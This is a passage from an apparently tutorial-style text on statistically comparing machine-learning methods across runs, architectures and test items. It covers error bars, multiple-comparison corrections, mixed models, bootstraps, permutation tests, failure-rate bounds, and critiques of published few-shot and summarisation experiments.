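The invented experiment with four architectures shows that separate intervals can be misleading. Method A's means on the four architectures are 70, 78, 74 and 82. Their standard deviation is 5.16 points and the standard error of their mean is 2.58. With three degrees of freedom the multiplier is 3.18, so the interval runs from 67.8 to 84.2. The same calculation for method B, with means of 73, 79, 78 and 82, gives an interval from 72.0 to 84.0, which lies entirely inside A's.

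Both intervals are wide because they include the differences between architectures, which cancel when one method's mean is subtracted from the other's. The two methods' means have a correlation of 0.97 across the four architectures. If the means were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.58² + 1.87²) = 3.19 points. The actual standard error is 0.91, and the interval for the gap runs from −0.9 to 4.9 points.

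The result is not significant here, so a reader who relied on overlap would have reached the same conclusion by luck. Suppose instead that B's means were 72.5, 79.5, 76.5 and 83.5. The gaps would be 2.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 1.5 points, still with a mean of 2. The interval for B would be 70.6 to 85.4, still mostly overlapping A's. But the gaps would vary so little that the interval for their mean would be 1.1 to 2.9 points, with p = 0.006.

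A mixed model has the same problem if the analyst uses it to compute one interval per method. The model with a method-by-architecture effect assumes the same variance for both methods and gives overlapping intervals of about 69.1 to 82.9 for A and 71.1 to 84.9 for B. A figure that shows the four gaps and the interval for their mean is much more informative about the comparison.

### What the error bars represent

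An error bar can show a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval, and all three look the same in a figure. It can also describe variation between runs or between test items. The table shows four kinds of bar for the opening example, in which method A averages 90% over five runs and method B averages 88%. The last row uses only the first run of each method, which happens to score the same as the method's mean.

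| Error bar | Method A | Method B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between runs | 87.8 to 92.2 | 85.8 to 90.2 | yes |
| Standard error over runs | 89.0 to 91.0 | 87.0 to 89.0 | just touch |
| 95% interval over runs | 87.2 to 92.8 | 85.2 to 90.8 | yes |
| 95% interval over 10,000 test images, one run | 89.4 to 90.6 | 87.4 to 88.6 | no |

Standard-deviation bars stay about the same length as runs are added, so a reader also needs to know the number of runs to judge from them whether two means differ.

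Standard-error bars are short, which makes differences look clearer than they are. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* notes that they are a 68% confidence interval in large samples but only a 58% interval with three observations. With five runs, they are a 63% interval. The standard-error bars in the table just touch, but the p-value is 0.20. Cumming's rule is that p is about 0.05 when the gap between the bars is one standard error, provided each mean comes from at least ten observations.

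Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars*, asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine journals to adjust a figure until two means were just significantly different. The 473 responses suggested that many did not distinguish adequately between standard-error bars and confidence intervals. Many also did not realize that it matters whether the means are independent or come from repeated measurements of the same people. Repeated measurements correspond to training both methods on the same architectures.

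The bars in the last row are much too short for comparing methods, because they measure uncertainty about two trained networks. Knopov and Shvai describe such an analysis as missing the seed level.

Error bars computed over test items can also be too long. For Picard's 10,000 CIFAR-10 runs, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.30 points over images, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.23 points. Knopov and Shvai found the same pattern in one of their case studies. The formula includes the variation from drawing a new set of images, but all the runs were tested on the same set. A caption therefore has to state what the bars measure and what the team repeated to obtain them.

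### False positives in a table of many methods

Four methods form six pairs, six methods form 15, and ten methods form 45. If all the methods are equally good and the analyst tests every pair at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is much higher than 5%. For six independent tests, it would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four language models of equal true ability answering the same 400 questions, and repeated the simulation 2,000 times. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs of models produced at least one false positive in 19.2% of repetitions.

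The rate is below 26% because the six tests are not independent. If model A scores high by chance, it will look better than B, C and D. Mandujano Reyes attributes the lower rate partly to the correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores on the same questions. That correlation isn't needed to explain it, because it cancels when we subtract one model's scores from another's. For four equally variable means with many observations, the theoretical rate is 20.3% whatever the correlation, which agrees with the simulation. For six means, the rate is about 37%.

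One way to reduce the error rate is to use an omnibus test, which checks whether all the methods could have the same mean by comparing the variation between their means with the noise. In the simulation, it gave a false positive in 5.2% of repetitions. A significant result does not show which methods differ, and it does not make uncorrected tests of the pairs safe. If one of ten methods is much worse than the rest, the omnibus test will almost always be significant, and the other nine can still produce false positives among their 36 pairs.

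The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with six pairs each p-value must be below 0.0083 to count as significant. It works no matter how the tests are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their individual probabilities. In the simulation, the rate of at least one false positive with this correction was 4.2%.

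Holm's method gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many differences. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose that k of the pairs really are equal. When the procedure reaches the first of these, all k are still untested, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of their k p-values is that small is at most 5%.

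Tukey's method uses the distribution of the gap between the highest and lowest of several means. With six methods and many observations, it requires two methods to differ by 2.85 standard errors of the difference, compared with 2.94 for Bonferroni and 1.96 without correction. It is exact only for balanced data with independent errors of equal variance. With a mixed model it is an approximation, and Mandujano Reyes recommends Holm or Bonferroni when the analyst needs a guarantee. Neither Holm nor Bonferroni needs a preliminary omnibus test, although Mandujano Reyes advises running one first.

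Cumming cites the statistician Saville, who defends testing without a correction for multiple comparisons, as long as researchers treat significant differences as leads to follow up and not as established findings. This is reasonable for an exploratory table that shows every comparison, but much less convincing when researchers pick the largest of 45 gaps and present it as the result.

### Six language models and 15 comparisons

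Mandujano Reyes also applied these methods to real data from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Six openly available language models with six or seven billion parameters answered the same 1,497 questions. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs had p-values below 0.05, and three remained significant after correction. The table shows Holm's method applied to the five.

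| Pair | Gap in points | p | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 | below 0.001 | 0.0033 | significant |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 4.0 | 0.001 | 0.0036 | significant |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B | 3.8 | 0.003 | 0.0038 | significant |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 3.7 | 0.009 | 0.0042 | stop |
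| Yi-6B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 3.3 | 0.010 | | not tested |

The two pairs that lose significance after the correction may still differ. Mandujano Reyes calls them indistinguishable from noise, but the correction shows only that the evidence for a difference is too weak when 15 comparisons are made.

If we calculate a 95% interval for each model from its accuracy and standard error, only the first pair in the table has intervals that don't overlap, so a reader judging by overlap would miss two differences that remain significant after a strict correction. Armstrong and Poirier's approach works well here. 84% intervals separate exactly the five pairs with p below 0.05, and 90% intervals separate exactly the three that remain significant after correction.

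The number of comparisons depends on what the team planned. Suppose it had chosen Mistral-7B-v0.1 as a baseline before seeing any scores and planned only to compare the other five models with it. Holm's thresholds would then start at 0.05/5, and the gap to Qwen1.5-7B-Chat would be significant because its p-value of 0.009 is below its threshold of 0.0167. A team that picked the baseline because it came first in the table could not use these thresholds.

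Mandujano Reyes then analysed the same answers with a mixed model. The first version had a random intercept for each subject but not for each question, and gave a standard error of 1.57 points for a gap between models. Adding an intercept for each question reduced this to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from paired tests, because the mixed model then accounted for some questions being harder for all the models compared. With both intercepts, the third pair had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes presents this as a borderline case that depends on the choice of statistical model. It also depends on the choice of correction, since the difference is significant under Holm's threshold of 0.0038 and under Tukey's test, which gives an adjusted p-value of 0.040.

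Neither version lets the gap between two models vary by subject. The omnibus test has 7,480 degrees of freedom because it treats individual questions as the evidence. That suits a claim about similar questions in these 14 subjects. A claim about new subjects would require a model-by-subject effect in the mixed model, just as a claim about new architectures requires a method-by-architecture effect.

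The study also compares finished models, not training methods. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 scored 5.3 points below Mistral-7B-v0.1, but the data can't show how much of that gap would recur if the fine-tuning were repeated.

The same corrections apply to training methods, with architectures or runs in place of questions. With four methods on four architectures, the method-by-architecture variation has (4 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 9 degrees of freedom, compared with 3 for two methods. Tukey's multiplier for a 95% interval is then 3.12, slightly less than the 3.18 for a single comparison of two methods. The added degrees of freedom offset the correction for multiple comparisons, but only if the gap between every pair of methods varies equally across architectures, which four architectures are too few to check.

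## Simulation studies of whether the p-values can be trusted

If two methods are equally good, a p-value below 0.05 should occur in 5% of experiments. Researchers can rarely check this on real networks because they do not know the true difference between the methods, but in a simulation they choose it. They generate thousands of data sets with a true difference of zero and apply the same test to each. The share of significant results is the false-positive rate. Repeating this with a nonzero difference gives the test's power, the share of data sets in which the result is significant when a difference exists. Both estimates have sampling error. If the true false-positive rate is 5%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 simulated data sets and 0.2 with 10,000.

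### Four tests of the same two-point gap

Mixed-model software offers several tests of a fixed effect, which differ mainly in how they allow for uncertainty in the estimated variances. The choice of test matters in the invented experiment on four architectures, where the gaps were 3, 1, 4 and 0 points. Model two, which lets the gap vary, estimated a mean gap of 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.913.

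The **Wald z test**, which statsmodels uses, divides the estimate by its standard error and compares the result, 2.19, with a normal distribution, which gives p = 0.03.

The **likelihood-ratio test** fits the model by maximum likelihood with and without the method effect, doubles the difference between the log-likelihoods, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. In this balanced design, the statistic depends only on the gaps. The squared gaps sum to 26, and the squared deviations of the gaps from their mean sum to 10, so the statistic is 4 × log(26/10) = 3.82, and p = 0.051. The chi-squared distribution is accurate only when there are many architectures.

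**Satterthwaite's method**, the default in lmerTest, uses a t distribution instead, with this formula for its degrees of freedom:

degrees of freedom = 2 × (SE²)² / var(SE²)

Here the squared standard error is 0.833 and its estimated variance is 0.463, which gives 2 × 0.833²/0.463 = 3 degrees of freedom and p = 0.12.

The **Kenward-Roger method**, published in 1997, also uses a t distribution but corrects the standard error first. When architectures have different numbers of runs, the usual standard error tends to be too small because it ignores the error in estimating the weight the model gives each architecture. With equal numbers of runs, no correction is needed, so p is again 0.12. The lmerTest package of Kuznetsova and colleagues offers this method as an option.

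We can calculate the false-positive rates for a balanced comparison of two methods without a simulation if the gaps are normally distributed and the fit is not singular.

| Architectures | Wald z | Likelihood ratio | Satterthwaite or Kenward-Roger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.5% | 11.5% | 5% |
| 8 | 9.1% | 7.6% | 5% |
| 12 | 7.6% | 6.6% | 5% |
| 30 | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5% |

The table omits the number of runs because extra runs cannot make up for having too few architectures. The tests rank in the same order in simulations of psychology experiments, where a dozen or more participants each respond to a dozen or more items. In those simulations, the false positive rates of Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger stay close to 5% as long as the analyst fits the model by REML.

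A parametric bootstrap is a slower alternative. It generates new data sets from the fitted model without the method effect, repeats the likelihood-ratio calculation on each, and compares the observed statistic with the resulting statistics instead of with a chi-squared distribution.

### Simulations with fewer than five groups

A common rule in ecology is that a random effect needs at least five levels, which would rule out treating architecture as a random effect when there are only four. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, note that this threshold seems arbitrary, since psychologists ask for 10 to 20 levels and sociologists for 30 to 50. They simulated the effect of temperature on plant height on two to eight mountains, with about 200 plants per mountain on average, and generated 5,000 data sets for each case.

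When temperature had the same effect on every mountain, almost every model had a false-positive rate of 5%, even with two mountains. Only a model with an unnecessary random slope had a lower rate. The choice of model mattered much more when the effect varied between mountains, as a method's advantage may vary between architectures. An ordinary regression that ignored the mountains gave a false positive in about 20% of data sets when the effect varied slightly and 80% when it varied more. The correct mixed model stayed below 5% as long as the fit was not singular. The paper attributes its p-values to both Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger, so its results cannot show which works better.

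*Should I use fixed effects or random effects* (Gomes, 2022) simulated tree heights at 3, 5 or 10 sites, with 30, 60 or 120 trees in total and 10,000 data sets for each combination. The 95% confidence intervals for the fixed effects generally contained the true value about 95% of the time. Coverage for the mixed model was somewhat lower with 30 trees, but the number of sites made no clear difference. The estimated variance between sites was too low, especially with few sites. Gomes concluded that fewer than five levels of the random effect may be acceptable if the analyst cares only about the fixed effects.

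That conclusion does not carry over to a claim about new architectures. In Gomes's simulation, sites differed only in average tree height, and sunlight had the same effect at every site. This corresponds to model one. The simulation has no equivalent of the method-by-architecture effect, the effect that makes four architectures so few.

The varying temperature effect that Oberpriller and colleagues simulated is a closer match, although 200 plants give a more precise estimate of the slope on one mountain than five runs per method give of the gap on one architecture. Noisier gaps will make singular fits more common unless the true gaps vary a lot. The simulated mountains were also random draws from a normal distribution, whereas teams choose their architectures and often pick related ones. Comparing methods is easier in one respect, because with two methods and equal numbers of runs, the t-test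 on the gaps has a false-positive rate of exactly 5% for normally distributed gaps, even with three or four architectures. With so few architectures, however, the test has low power and the interval is wide.

### Should the model include every possible random effect?

Dale Barr and colleagues (2013) advised researchers to "keep it maximal". Bolker (2024), in *choosing random effects terms in mixed models*, explains that the maximal model contains every random effect that the design could identify with unlimited data. If every architecture has several runs of both methods, the maximal model lets the gap between methods vary across architectures. With only one run of each method per architecture, the model cannot separate that variation from the residual.

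Hannes Matuschek, Douglas Bates and colleagues replied in 2017 that unnecessary random effects reduce power. As Bolker describes their procedure, the analyst starts with the full model, removes the correlations between random effects, then removes the random slopes one by one. A term stays only if a likelihood-ratio test gives p below 0.2, a threshold that discards terms less readily than the usual 0.05.

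With two methods and equal numbers of runs, the correlation does not affect the comparison, so the dispute is only about the method-by-architecture effect. The table shows the results of three policies on the invented design, which has four architectures, five runs per cell and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The false-positive rates are for true gaps that vary across architectures with a standard deviation of 1.56 points, the estimate from the example. The power is for a gap of 1.5 points that is the same on every architecture.

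| Policy | False positives when the gap varies | Power when the gap is constant |
|---|---|---|
| Always let the gap vary (t-test on the four gaps) | 5% | 57% |
| Never let it vary (model one) | 25% | 87% |
| Let it vary only if p is below 0.2 | about 12% | about 81% |

Matuschek and colleagues are right that the maximal model can greatly reduce power. Here it loses 30 percentage points when the extra term is unnecessary. But their procedure produces more than twice the intended rate of false positives in this design. With four architectures, the likelihood-ratio test would lead to dropping a real method-by-architecture effect of this size in about 44% of experiments. The test detects varying effects much better with dozens of participants, as in many psychology experiments, so their advice makes more sense there.

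Oberpriller and colleagues agree with Barr. They argue that it is better for a test to be too strict than too lenient, because some analysts try several analyses and report only the significant ones. For a claim about new architectures, it is safest to let the gap between training methods vary across architectures, whatever the preliminary test shows.

With more than two methods, the full model soon becomes too large. Bolker simulated a forest experiment with four plots, five treatments and six replicates of each combination. The full model has 15 variances and covariances for the differences between plots, and its fit was singular. Bolker then compared simpler versions by AIC, a score that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. The best version had a random intercept for each plot and another for each combination of plot and treatment, even though the data came from the full model.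 Model two has the same structure, so the covariances can be simplified while still letting treatment effects vary.

### After a singular fit

A singular fit, in which a variance is estimated as zero or a correlation as exactly 1 or −1, can occur even when the true variance is positive. In the invented design, REML would estimate the variance of the gap as zero in 59% of experiments if the gap were constant, and in 15% if the gap varied with a standard deviation of 1.56 points.

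The second case is dangerous because the model calculates the standard error as if the gap were constant. If two equally good methods produced a singular fit, using the standard error and degrees of freedom from model one would give a false positive nearly 30% of the time. In the simulations of Oberpriller and colleagues, the false positive rate was about 10% after a singular fit. When the fit was not singular, the rate rose from 1% with two mountains to 3% with eight.

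They advise starting with correlated random intercepts and slopes, removing the correlation if the fit is singular, and switching to fixed effects if it is still singular. The last step is easy to misapply. In their fixed-effects analysis, they estimated a separate slope for each mountain and used a bootstrap to find the average slope and its standard error. The low false-positive rates suggest that this standard error included the differences between mountains, because a test based only on the noise within mountains would have produced many false positives when the slopes varied. The result of an ordinary fixed-effects regression, like the one that gave p = 0.0002 on the invented data, applies only to the architectures tested.

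Bolker notes that an analyst can also keep the singular model, which is theoretically valid, although some later calculations become less reliable. Another option Bolker lists is a weak Bayesian prior on the standard deviation, which can keep the estimate away from zero. The R package `blme` does this with a gamma prior, which typically moves a zero estimate up by about one standard error.

For two methods with equal numbers of runs, the simplest solution is a t-test on the gaps, which does not estimate the variance components separately. In the earlier variant, the gaps are 2.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 1.5 points, and the noise between runs is unchanged. The gaps vary less than we would expect from that noise alone, so the mixed model is singular. It gives a standard error of 0.46 points and, with 35 degrees of freedom, a p-value of about 0.0001. The t-test gives a standard error of 0.29 points, which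 is probably too small by chance, and with three degrees of freedom p = 0.006. A cautious team could combine the larger standard error with three degrees of freedom, which gives an interval from 0.5 to 3.5 points.

### Skewed and two-peaked scores

All these calculations assume roughly normal scores. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so scores may bunch near the top with a tail of poor runs, and training that sometimes fails can produce two separate peaks. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, checked six common tests on simulated scores. They drew the scores from normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions, set the two algorithms' true means or medians equal, and repeated each comparison 1,000 times.

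When both algorithms had the same distribution, the t-test and Welch's test, a version that allows unequal variances, had false-positive rates close to the intended level, even for two-peaked scores. They were less reliable when the algorithms differed in spread or shape. If both distributions were skewed and one had twice the standard deviation of the other, the false-positive rate was about 7% even with more than 50 runs. It rose to about 10% when a normal distribution was compared with a more variable skewed one. Skew causes these errors because a sample that happens to miss the long tail gives poor estimates of both the mean and the spread.

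Rank tests, such as the Mann-Whitney test, replace the scores with their order from lowest to highest. Researchers often recommend them for non-normal data, but they did worse in several cases. With two-peaked scores of unequal spread, their false-positive rate was above 10% at every sample size. When only one distribution was skewed, the rate rose with the number of runs. This happens because a rank test measures whether a run of one algorithm beats a run of the other more than half the time, which can be true even when the medians are equal. More runs make this difference easier to detect.

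The results on real scores were less worrying. Colas and colleagues trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms 192 times each on a simulated running task. They shifted the scores so that both algorithms had the same centre, then drew samples from them. Only one of the rank tests showed a small rise in false positives. Welch's test is a sensible default when each run gives one score and the team wants to compare means, but it cannot detect failures that are not in the sample. If a method fails in 20% of its runs, five runs will include no failure about a third of the time.

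### Permutation tests

A permutation test does not assume that scores are normally distributed. If the two methods produce the same distribution of scores, every way of assigning the labels A and B to the runs is equally likely. The ten runs in the opening example can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. In 64 of these splits, the means differ by at least the observed two points, so p = 64/252 = 0.25, compared with 0.20 from the t-test.

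*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) recommends a test of this kind for comparing algorithms on a fixed set of tasks. The test exchanges runs between two algorithms and uses a statistic based on each algorithm's average rank across the tasks. For comparing many pairs of algorithms, the paper recommends the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results and is less strict than limiting the chance of any false positive.

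Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per algorithm, because the false-positive rate was too high with fewer than five. However, if a test counts every possible split, including the observed one, its false-positive rate cannot exceed 5% when both methods have the same distribution. The high rates therefore probably come from how they implemented the test. Even a correct implementation cannot give very small p-values with few runs. Three runs per method allow only 20 splits, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.10.

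The same limitation applies to architectures. To test a claim about new architectures, the team swaps the two method labels for a whole architecture at a time, which reverses the sign of that architecture's gap. Four gaps allow 16 combinations of signs, so p cannot be below 0.125. For the gaps 3, 1, 4 and 0, p is 0.25. A team needs at least six architectures to get a p-value below 0.05 from this test.

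### Bootstraps over runs and test items

To compute a bootstrap interval, the analyst draws five scores from each method's five runs, allowing repeats, and records the difference between the two means. After thousands of repetitions, the range covering the middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

With few runs, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. Five scores spread less around their own mean than around the true mean, and the bootstrap doesn't use the larger multiplier that the t distribution provides. In the opening example, the bootstrap interval is roughly −0.5 to 4.5 points, compared with −1.3 to 5.3 from the t-test. With five normally distributed scores per method, the bootstrap's false-positive rate would be about 12%. In their 2018 paper, Colas and colleagues measured about 10% by repeatedly splitting runs of one algorithm into two groups. When they compared two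 variants of an algorithm with five runs each, the bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero, while Welch's test gave p = 0.1. The 2018 paper advises against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, and the 2019 paper raises this minimum to 50.

Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, had enough runs to use the bootstrap. They trained each algorithm with 50 seeds, took the difference in scores for each seed, and resampled the 50 differences 50,000 times. The final difference between their new method and a version that had extra information was −0.1 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.1. They tested all the agents on the same 50 simulated episodes, so the interval does not include the uncertainty from choosing other episodes.

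The Multi-Bootstrap accounts for uncertainty from both the training runs and the test items. Researchers developed it for MultiBERTs, a collection of BERT language models trained with different seeds. It starts from a table with one row per run and one column per test item. Each repetition draws rows and columns at random with replacement, then calculates the difference between the methods from the selected entries. It uses the same columns for both methods because they were tested on the same items, and the same seeds if the runs are paired by seed. The resulting interval applies to new runs tested on new items of the same kind, but with five seeds it is still too narrow, however many items there are.

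Bootstrapping four architectures is even riskier. For gaps of 3, 1, 4 and 0 points, the 95% bootstrap interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 and excludes zero, while the 95% t interval runs from −0.9 to 4.9 and includes it.

### Logistic mixed models

A logistic mixed model analyses each answer as right or wrong instead of summarising a run by its accuracy. It describes the log-odds of a correct answer, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of being correct. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the model never predicts an accuracy above 100%. In R, a model for 40 networks and 10,000 images could be:

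```
glmer(correct ~ method + (1 | architecture/method)
              + (1 | run) + (1 | image),
      data = answers, family = binomial)
```

The `run` term needs a different label for every trained network. Leaving out this term would be pseudoreplication. The `image` term allows some images to be harder than others for every network.

The method coefficient is a difference in log-odds, so its size in percentage points depends on the starting accuracy. An improvement from 88% to 90% is a difference of 0.205. The same difference raises accuracy from 50% to 55.1%, but from 98% only to 98.4%. A gap that shrinks in percentage points on the best architectures may be constant in log-odds, so the team should decide in advance which scale matters to its readers.

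The logistic model does not solve the problem of few architectures, because the standard output of `glmer` uses the Wald z test, which had a false-positive rate of 14.5% with four architectures in the calculation above. The model also does not solve the problem of failed runs. It assumes that run effects are normally distributed, but runs at 10% and 99% accuracy form two groups in log-odds just as clearly as they do in accuracy.

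### Estimating how often training fails

As with the LeNet5 runs, an average that includes failures can describe a network that training almost never produces. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, fine-tuned language models to detect made-up answers. They ran 36 recipes 59 times each, where a recipe is a combination of a model and an amount of training data. They counted a run as a failure if its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on true and made-up answers, was below 0.70. Of the 27 recipes whose mean reached 0.70, 15 failed in more than one run in ten. One recipe had a mean of 0.884, but most of its runs scored about 0.97 and 12 of the 59 failed.

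Choi and colleagues propose publishing a "recipe card" that reports the number of failures and an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were 10%, the probability of 22 successes in a row would be 0.9²², or 9.8%. A team that sees no failure in 22 runs can therefore say with 90% confidence that the rate is at most 10%. In general, to show with confidence 1 − δ that the rate is at most ε, a team needs at least

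N = log δ / log(1 − ε)

runs, rounded up, with no failures. A limit of 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 runs, and a limit of 1% with 99% confidence takes 459. Five successful runs show very little, because at 90% confidence the failure rate could still be 37%.

If some runs fail, the upper limit is the highest failure rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would still have a probability of at least δ. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which needs no normal approximation. At 90% confidence, the limit is 28.6% for 12 failures in 59 runs and would be about 44% for the four failures in 16 LeNet5 runs. Corazza and colleagues used a similar method, the Wilson interval, to estimate the chance that a newly trained agent learns the right strategy. When all 50 agents did so, the 95% interval ran from 92.9% to 100%.

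The team has to define failure and set the number of runs before training, and count every run, including those it would normally discard. The limit applies only to the recipe tested. Choi and colleagues found no failures in 59 runs of one BERT recipe, but when they adapted the recipe to dialogue data, 20 of 29 runs failed. A good recipe can also miss the target by chance. If its true failure rate is 5%, it has only a 32% chance of completing 22 runs without a failure.

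Comparing the failure rates of two methods takes more runs than many people expect. If one method fails in four of 16 runs and the other in none, Fisher's exact test, a permutation test for counts, gives p = 0.10. A team can also compare the mean accuracy of the successful runs, but only alongside the failure rates, because a method that turns failures into mediocre successes would lower that mean even though it made training more reliable.

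## Published training experiments analysed with mixed models

With real training scores, unlike in a simulation, an analyst doesn't know which effects are present and has to decide which to include in the model. That choice can determine whether a gap between methods is statistically significant. In one published experiment on text summarisation, the p-value for a 3.1-point gap can be practically zero or about 0.4, depending on which effects the model treats as random.

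### Few-shot image classifiers

*DECoVaC* concerns few-shot learning, in which a network learns to recognise new classes of image from a few examples, here five per class. The plan was for 9,000 runs, combining three algorithms (Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks and TADAM), two optimisers, ten seeds, fifteen sets of hyperparameters per seed and ten reruns of each combination. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. A rerun uses the same seed and hyperparameters again, to measure the noise that seeds do not control.

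The fitted model has random intercepts for the seed and for the set of hyperparameters. It gives these variance components for accuracy:

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation in points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | 0.00179 | 4.2 | 79% |
| Residual | 0.00043 | 2.1 | 19% |
| Seed | 0.00003 | 0.6 | 1% |

The hyperparameters clearly account for the largest share of the variance, but that share depends on the ranges the researchers chose. The learning rate could range from 0.0001 to 0.1 for Matching Networks but stayed close to 0.005 for Prototypical Networks. The model estimates one variance for all three algorithms, so it cannot show which of them is sensitive to its hyperparameters.

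The estimated seed variance probably understates the effect of seeds. Every algorithm used the same ten seed numbers, and the model appears to fit one intercept per seed number, shared across algorithms, which would leave most of the initialisation effect in the residual.

The paper first defines H1 as the hypothesis that results are stable across reruns with the same seed, and H3 as the hypothesis that they are stable across different seeds, but it swaps these labels in the results. By the original definitions, the tests reject stability across seeds (H3) and across hyperparameters (H2), but do not reject stability across reruns (H1).

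The paper then takes the last result as confirmation that reruns are stable, but the result doesn't show this. For Matching Networks with the Adam optimiser, the 95% interval for the difference between reruns is −6.1 to 4.8 points, and the other intervals are about as wide. A five-point difference would matter when choosing a few-shot algorithm. To show stability, the researchers would have needed an equivalence margin and intervals within it.

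The intervals are also much wider than the design should produce. Reruns share their seed and hyperparameters, so those effects should cancel out of the difference. The F test has 11 numerator degrees of freedom, so the model compared 12 groups, or two sets of reruns for each of the six combinations of algorithm and optimiser. The planned ten sets would have made 60 groups. The printed log-likelihood also suggests about 1,000 runs instead of 9,000. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of a difference between reruns should be about 0.3 points, but the published value is 2.7 for most combinations. Different hyperparameters in the two sets, with about five configurations in each, could explain a value that large. The data may therefore provide much better evidence about stability than the published intervals do.

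The 12 groups differ significantly (F = 28), but the paper doesn't report each algorithm's mean accuracy or the gap between any two algorithms. Its results support a claim about sources of variation but don't show which algorithm is best.

### A summarisation method that wins or loses with its settings

Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, tested a published method for fine-tuning BART, a language model, to summarise news articles. The method, R3F, adds a penalty, weighted by a number λ, when small random noise in the model's internal representation of the text changes the model's output. The original paper reported the best result from ten seeds. It listed three values of λ and two types of noise but did not say which combination produced that result.

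Hagmann and colleagues trained 18 networks with ordinary fine-tuning as a baseline. For R3F they trained 30, one for every combination of three λ values, two noise types and five seeds. They scored the summaries with Rouge, which measures how much their wording overlaps with human-written summaries. Rouge-1 counts matching single words, Rouge-2 matching pairs of words, and Rouge-L uses the longest matching sequence.

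| Comparison | Score | Baseline | R3F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network of each | Rouge-1 | 44.15 | 44.72 |
| All networks | Rouge-1 | 44.15 | 41.06 |
| All networks | Rouge-2 | 21.30 | 19.00 |
| All networks | Rouge-L | 40.84 | 36.40 |

All four differences have p < 0.0001, so R3F is significantly better in the first row and significantly worse in the other three. The first row compares two trained networks, and it favours R3F because R3F had 30 networks to choose from and the baseline had 18.

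In a separate mixed model of the R3F Rouge-1 scores, differences between articles account for 55.8% of the variance, λ for 15.0%, seeds for 0.7%, noise type for 0.3% and the residual for 27.1%. The standard deviation is 5.0 points for λ and 1.1 points for seeds.

Most of the drop in Rouge-2 seems to come from the largest value, λ = 0.1, which scored lower than the other two. If the two smaller values work equally well, a mean of 41.06 and a standard deviation of 5.0 points put them at about 44.0 and λ = 0.1 at about 35.2. R3F with a sensible λ would then be roughly level with the baseline. This is more useful to know than whether R3F is better or worse overall, because anyone who tunes λ on development data would soon drop the bad value.

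### How certain is the reversal?

The printed model behind these p-values has a fixed effect for the method and a random intercept for each test article, but no random effect for the run, the seed or λ. Hagmann and colleagues argue that this model can account for variation from training because the analysis includes scores from all the networks. Those scores affect the means and the residual variance, but without a run effect the model treats one network's scores on thousands of articles as independent, which is pseudoreplication.

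The printed variances are enough to estimate roughly what other models would give. The table applies to the 3.1-point gap in Rouge-1 and assumes 10,000 test articles, which affects only the first row.

| Random effects besides the article | Standard error in points | p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | below 0.0001 |
| Run | 1.0 | 0.004 |
| Seed, with λ and noise type fixed | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| λ, noise type and seed | 3.0 | 0.4 |

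The printed test therefore overstates certainty, by an amount that depends on the claim. It is reasonable to treat λ as fixed, because the three values came from the original paper and anyone can reuse them. The third row then applies, and R3F is still significantly worse on average over this grid. The last row would suit a claim about other values of λ, but it has only about two degrees of freedom, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −10 to 16 points.

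The evidence suggests that the fitted model, like the printed one, had no run effect, although the two could in principle differ. Riezler and Hagmann give the same equations, without a run effect, in their tutorial slides, *Significance*. A random intercept for each run would give a p-value of about 0.004, but the paper reports p < 0.0001 and the slides list 0.0 for this example. *Validity, Reliability, and Significance*, Heidelberg University's web page for their textbook, offers data and code for the same experiment. The formula in that code would show whether the model included a run effect, and adding one would be a small change.

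In the doctoral thesis *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning Experiments* (2023), Hagmann argues that a suitable test must allow for randomness from the training data, the hyperparameters and the test data, which is a stricter standard than the printed model meets. Like Dietterich, Hagmann distinguishes comparing algorithms from comparing single trained networks.

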